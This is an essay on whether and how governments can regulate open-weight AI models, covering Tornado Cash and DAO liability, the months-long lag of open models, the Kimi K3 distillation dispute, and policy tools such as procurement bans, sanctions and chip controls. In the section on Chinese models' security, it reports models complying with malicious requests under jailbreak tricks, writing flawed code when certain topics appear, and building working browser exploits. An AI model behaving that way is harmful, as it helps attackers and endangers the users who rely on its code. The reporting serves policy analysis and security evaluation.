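Prosecutors charged the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, which each carry up to 20 years.

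Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. Storm has also asked her to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. She heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled when CVJ.CH reported the retrial date. Storm's lawyers cite *Cox* to argue that knowing about criminal users is not enough to convict him, though that decision interpreted copyright law, not the criminal laws in this case.

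Someone accused of running a payments business is in a different position from an AI developer who only publishes weights. They are more like a person who builds a nudification app, maintains its website and collects fees while knowing what customers do with it. Prosecutors could point to that ongoing business even if every part of the app were open-source.

### Members of an ownerless organisation can be partners

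Many blockchain projects hand decisions to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of its digital tokens vote on proposals. Some DAOs never register as companies, and US courts have been willing to treat them as ordinary partnerships, whose members can be personally liable for their debts.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users sued after a hacker stole about $55 million from a lending service. A federal judge in California let their negligence claim proceed against token holders because the complaint plausibly described a partnership. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another judge in California allowed a claim against large investors who had allegedly helped run the organisation, but dismissed the claim against one investor whose involvement the complaint had not shown. Both judges ruled before trial, on the plaintiffs' allegations alone.

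A regulator has also won a case directly against a DAO. In 2023 a federal court ordered Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx DAO, to pay about $640,000 for offering illegal trading services and to shut down its website. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so it is unclear how well the regulator's argument would hold up against an active opponent.

These cases could matter for models trained by networks of strangers. A partnership generally requires people to carry on a business together as co-owners for profit. Volunteers who lend computers to Petals for free do not fit that description well, but contributors who vote on what a network trains and share its revenue fit it much better. The payments that attract enough computing power for a large training run could therefore also make participants liable.

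Even then, a court could collect only from members it could find. It would also be unfair to make someone who supplies one graphics card pay for a decision made by a few large token holders. That is a good reason to distinguish people who govern a network from those who only supply machines.

### How AI differs from the earlier software

| | Cost of making it | Updates and hardware | Ease of copying | Harm from one copy |
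|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption program | One skilled person's work | Occasional fixes; any computer | Seconds | Can hide one group's messages |
| Pirated song or film | High for the studio; almost nothing for the copier | No updates; any computer | Minutes | A few lost sales |
| Tornado Cash | A small team's work | No updates to the pools; runs on Ethereum | Easy, but a new copy has no users | Little without a crowd |
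| Largest open-weight models | Many millions of dollars | Runs without updates; needs a powerful server for fast use | Hours or days | Possibly a major cyberattack or mass casualties |
| Small modified model | Often under $100 once the original is public | Runs without updates; a laptop or gaming computer | Minutes | Serious abuse of particular people |

File-sharing networks and mixers depend on having many users. A BitTorrent download slows down or fails when too few people share the file, and Tornado Cash hides payments poorly when few people use it. Enforcement that drives away ordinary users therefore makes both services worse for those who stay. A downloaded model works just as well when few people use it, although it will fall behind newer models.

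The possible size of the harm also changes what counts as success. If blocking cuts music piracy by 90 per cent, it removes most of the problem. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the result depends on who still has a copy. Suppose N people have it and each has a small, independent chance q of using it that way. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in 100,000, then P is about 9.5 per cent with 10,000 copies and 1 per cent with 1,000. Cutting the number of copies by 90 per cent would be well worth doing if the remaining owners were a random sample, but they probably would not be, because the people most determined to misuse the model would try hardest to keep it. If enforcement removed copies only from 9,000 people who would never have caused a catastrophe, the risk would remain at about 9.5 per cent.

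## Can a country regulate open models released abroad?

A country can regulate how its own companies use foreign open models and can make future ones slower and more expensive to build, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This matters because the most capable open-weight models now come from China. Western regulators know whom to hold responsible, since the developers are companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but Chinese courts are unlikely to help them collect a fine.

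### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The calculation uses an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first closed model to reach that score 93 days earlier. By December the best closed model scored 368.

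The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. On 4 November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the gap was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Barry's study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores behind that figure in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). Some models' scores come from only a few tests, and the study predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

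Other tests suggest a smaller gap in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals, a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of its objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

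### What can a regulator do with a few months?

A regulator can treat the gap between closed models and similar open ones as a warning period. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, people will probably be able to download something similar a few months later. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict some of their best hacking models to selected partners, partly so that defenders can fix software before such abilities spread.

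Whether that is long enough depends on the danger. A software company may fix a flaw within weeks, but its users also have to install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Biological threats are much harder to defend against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a company statement that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years.

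Regulators can have more warning than the headline figures. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so officials who can test unreleased models could get that warning earlier. Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest open models themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

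### The dispute over Kimi K3

At the start of July 2026, the US government lifted export controls on Anthropic's closed model Fable, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. It could impose and later lift these restrictions because Anthropic controlled access to the model. Two weeks later, the government faced a model that it could not restrict in this way.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. In early tests, it performed close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. By 20 July there were reports that the Trump administration had revived a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

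ComplexDiscovery reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable on an industrial scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

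A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation the day before and credited the company's own design work. Several researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to copy Fable on that scale between Fable's public release and K3's completion. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. These are good reasons to doubt that K3 is merely a copy, but Moonshot could still have used some distillation.

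American companies then lobbied against a ban. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July, arguing that losing Chinese models would raise their costs and entrench a few large suppliers. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories, which numbered more than 270 by 3 August and included OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

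The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful distillation through targeted rules. Many of them had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models.

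Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. Amodei proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and wanted to settle the question through testing.

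Moonshot published K3's weights that same day despite the threat of sanctions. By the end of July, the administration had neither sanctioned the company nor put it on the Entity List.

### How much American companies rely on Chinese models

In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash, a delivery company, had signed the July letter.

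The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45 per cent of weekly token volume by April.

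The evidence on security is more mixed. In a 2025 test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, while American models complied with 8 per cent. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. But the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Newer models may be more secure. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, although it still helped develop cyberattacks.

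### What can a country do?

| Measure | Weights already downloaded | The next model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for market access | Duties on local businesses that use them | Can require documents and tests |
| Procurement ban | Contractors must stop using them | Reduces demand |
| Sanctions | May stop large hosts from selling access | Make funding and supplies harder to get |
| Chip controls | No effect | Slow its training |
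| Agreement with China | No effect | Could delay or prevent publication |

#### Conditions for market access

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Moonshot therefore probably came under the Act when it released K3 on Hugging Face, and would have to provide full documentation and appoint a representative in the EU.

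There is little public evidence of how well Chinese developers comply. DeepSeek has published a training-data summary, but it is poor. The position of Moonshot and Alibaba is unclear.

The Commission can collect a fine from a foreign provider only if the provider has property or business in Europe. Alibaba, which sells cloud services there, is therefore more exposed than a laboratory that only posts files. A developer can also give up the European market, as Tencent has done by excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its Hunyuan models. The provider's duties then pass to any European business that builds such a model into a product.

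Governments can test any model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so a foreign developer cannot prevent testing by refusing to cooperate. They can sometimes start earlier, as the British and American institutes did with K3 while it was available only as a service. A country could require a foreign model to pass such a test before it is used commercially, but if the model failed, the country would have to act against companies within its borders.

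#### Procurement bans

A procurement ban still works after people have downloaded a model's weights, because it governs what contractors may use. If a software company wants to sell to the US government, the government can require it to remove K3 from its products, whatever Moonshot does. This makes the ban a good way to protect government systems from insecure code or hidden instructions, but it does not stop criminals from using the model, because it binds only contractors.

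The ban would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, and reports that some of the year's largest American open releases are built on Chinese models. Banning every derived model would exclude many American products, but if the ban covered only the originals, a contractor could use a lightly fine-tuned copy under another name. Comparing weights could identify a crudely disguised copy, but officials would still need a rule for models whose American developer had done most of the training.

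Contractors would also lose some capability. By Raschka's measure, those switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would give up about three months of progress, which many would hardly notice. The bigger worry is that American companies release open models irregularly. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting AI laboratories from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent safety tests.

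#### Sanctions

Sanctions would restrict American dealings with a company such as Moonshot, while an Entity List designation would mainly restrict what Americans could supply to it. Either could make it harder for the company to fund or train its next model, but neither would remove existing copies of the last one.

Sanctions could still affect published weights through their licence. If Moonshot were under sanctions, a large American host could not lawfully sign the separate agreement that K3's licence requires. It might offer the model anyway, since Moonshot would struggle to sue, but a cautious host would probably drop it. Sanctions would not affect GLM-5.2 in this way, because its MIT licence requires no further agreement.

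It is less clear whether sanctions would stop someone from downloading free weights. The Treasury acted against Tornado Cash under the 1977 sanctions law, which does not let the president block the import of "information or informational materials". A user could argue that this exception covers model weights. Congress could avoid that argument by separately banning the use of particular models, although the ban might face a First Amendment challenge.

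#### Chip controls

Chip controls affect only future models. For years they had a large gap because Chinese laboratories could rent advanced chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department addressed this in an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. On 23 November the department added to the Entity List six others and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips.

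American policy had been much looser earlier in the year. By May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, all of them could do about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for thirty training runs at the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. The buyers would not have pooled their chips this way, but the figure shows how much computing power a licensing decision can control.

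The tighter rules already seem to be having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad.

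A simple calculation shows what that would do to the gap. If a new open model is L days behind on release and the next one arrives T days later, the average gap over that period is:

average gap = L + T / 2

If L is 64 days, as for K3.1 Pro, and a new model is released every six months, the average lag is about 155 days. With one release a year, it rises to about 246 days, or eight months. These figures assume that each new model comes equally close to the frontier and that no other developer releases a comparable model in between. Tom's Hardware similarly estimates a lag of up to nine months if defences against distillation also slow the Chinese laboratories.

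The effect of chip controls may not last. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers to get more from the chips they have. The controls may also encourage open release. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, suggests in The Decoder's article that Chinese companies publish weights partly because they lack the computing power to serve customers themselves. If so, the controls could delay Chinese models without making them any less open.

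#### Agreement with China

Of these measures, only an agreement with China could reliably stop a dangerous Chinese model before it is uploaded. The Chinese government can order Moonshot to test a model or withhold its weights, although China's current approval rules cover public services, not weights. Amodei argues that safety testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because a pandemic would harm China too.

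A narrow agreement on biology looks more realistic than one on hacking, because the two governments hack each other. Each country could test its own developers' models and promise to hold back any that gave serious help with a pandemic weapon. The other could check the weights after they were published, but that would be too late to prevent the harm from a broken promise.

Chinese developers have shown some restraint without an agreement. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's later training, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But GLM-5.3 could still build the Firefox attacks, and Ball doubts that the Chinese leadership takes the most extreme AI risks seriously. US reviews are voluntary and reportedly leave out open-weight models, so the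 United States would have little credibility asking Beijing to impose tests that American developers can skip.

### Do strict rules only move development abroad?

The July letter warned that early restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". This argument is strong when a rule covers only domestic developers. If Congress had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, people could already have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model. The ban would have prevented little misuse and left American companies more dependent on China. The relevant measure is what researchers at Stanford and Princeton call marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do.

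A country's rules are harder to escape if they apply to any model sold there. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, so a developer can't avoid it by moving unless it also gives up its European business. But the threat of losing a market is weaker against open-weight developers, who may earn little from the people who use their models and so lose little if a country blocks the free version. Closed providers took 96 per cent of the money spent on models through OpenRouter from May to September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

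Access to chips gives the United States more leverage, because Chinese laboratories need chips whether or not they charge for their models. The United States could use this leverage to slow the laboratories down or to bargain for safety tests, but the two aims conflict. A version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Congress was considering in November would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or providing remote access to them. If accepting safety tests would not restore their access, the ban would give Chinese developers no reason to accept them.

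The argument about moving development abroad is also weaker for American models that are ahead of every open rival. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, it would give everyone abilities that no open Chinese model yet offers. A law preventing the release would delay the spread of those abilities by roughly the time open models lag behind closed ones, which is three months overall and perhaps six in hacking. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the delay.
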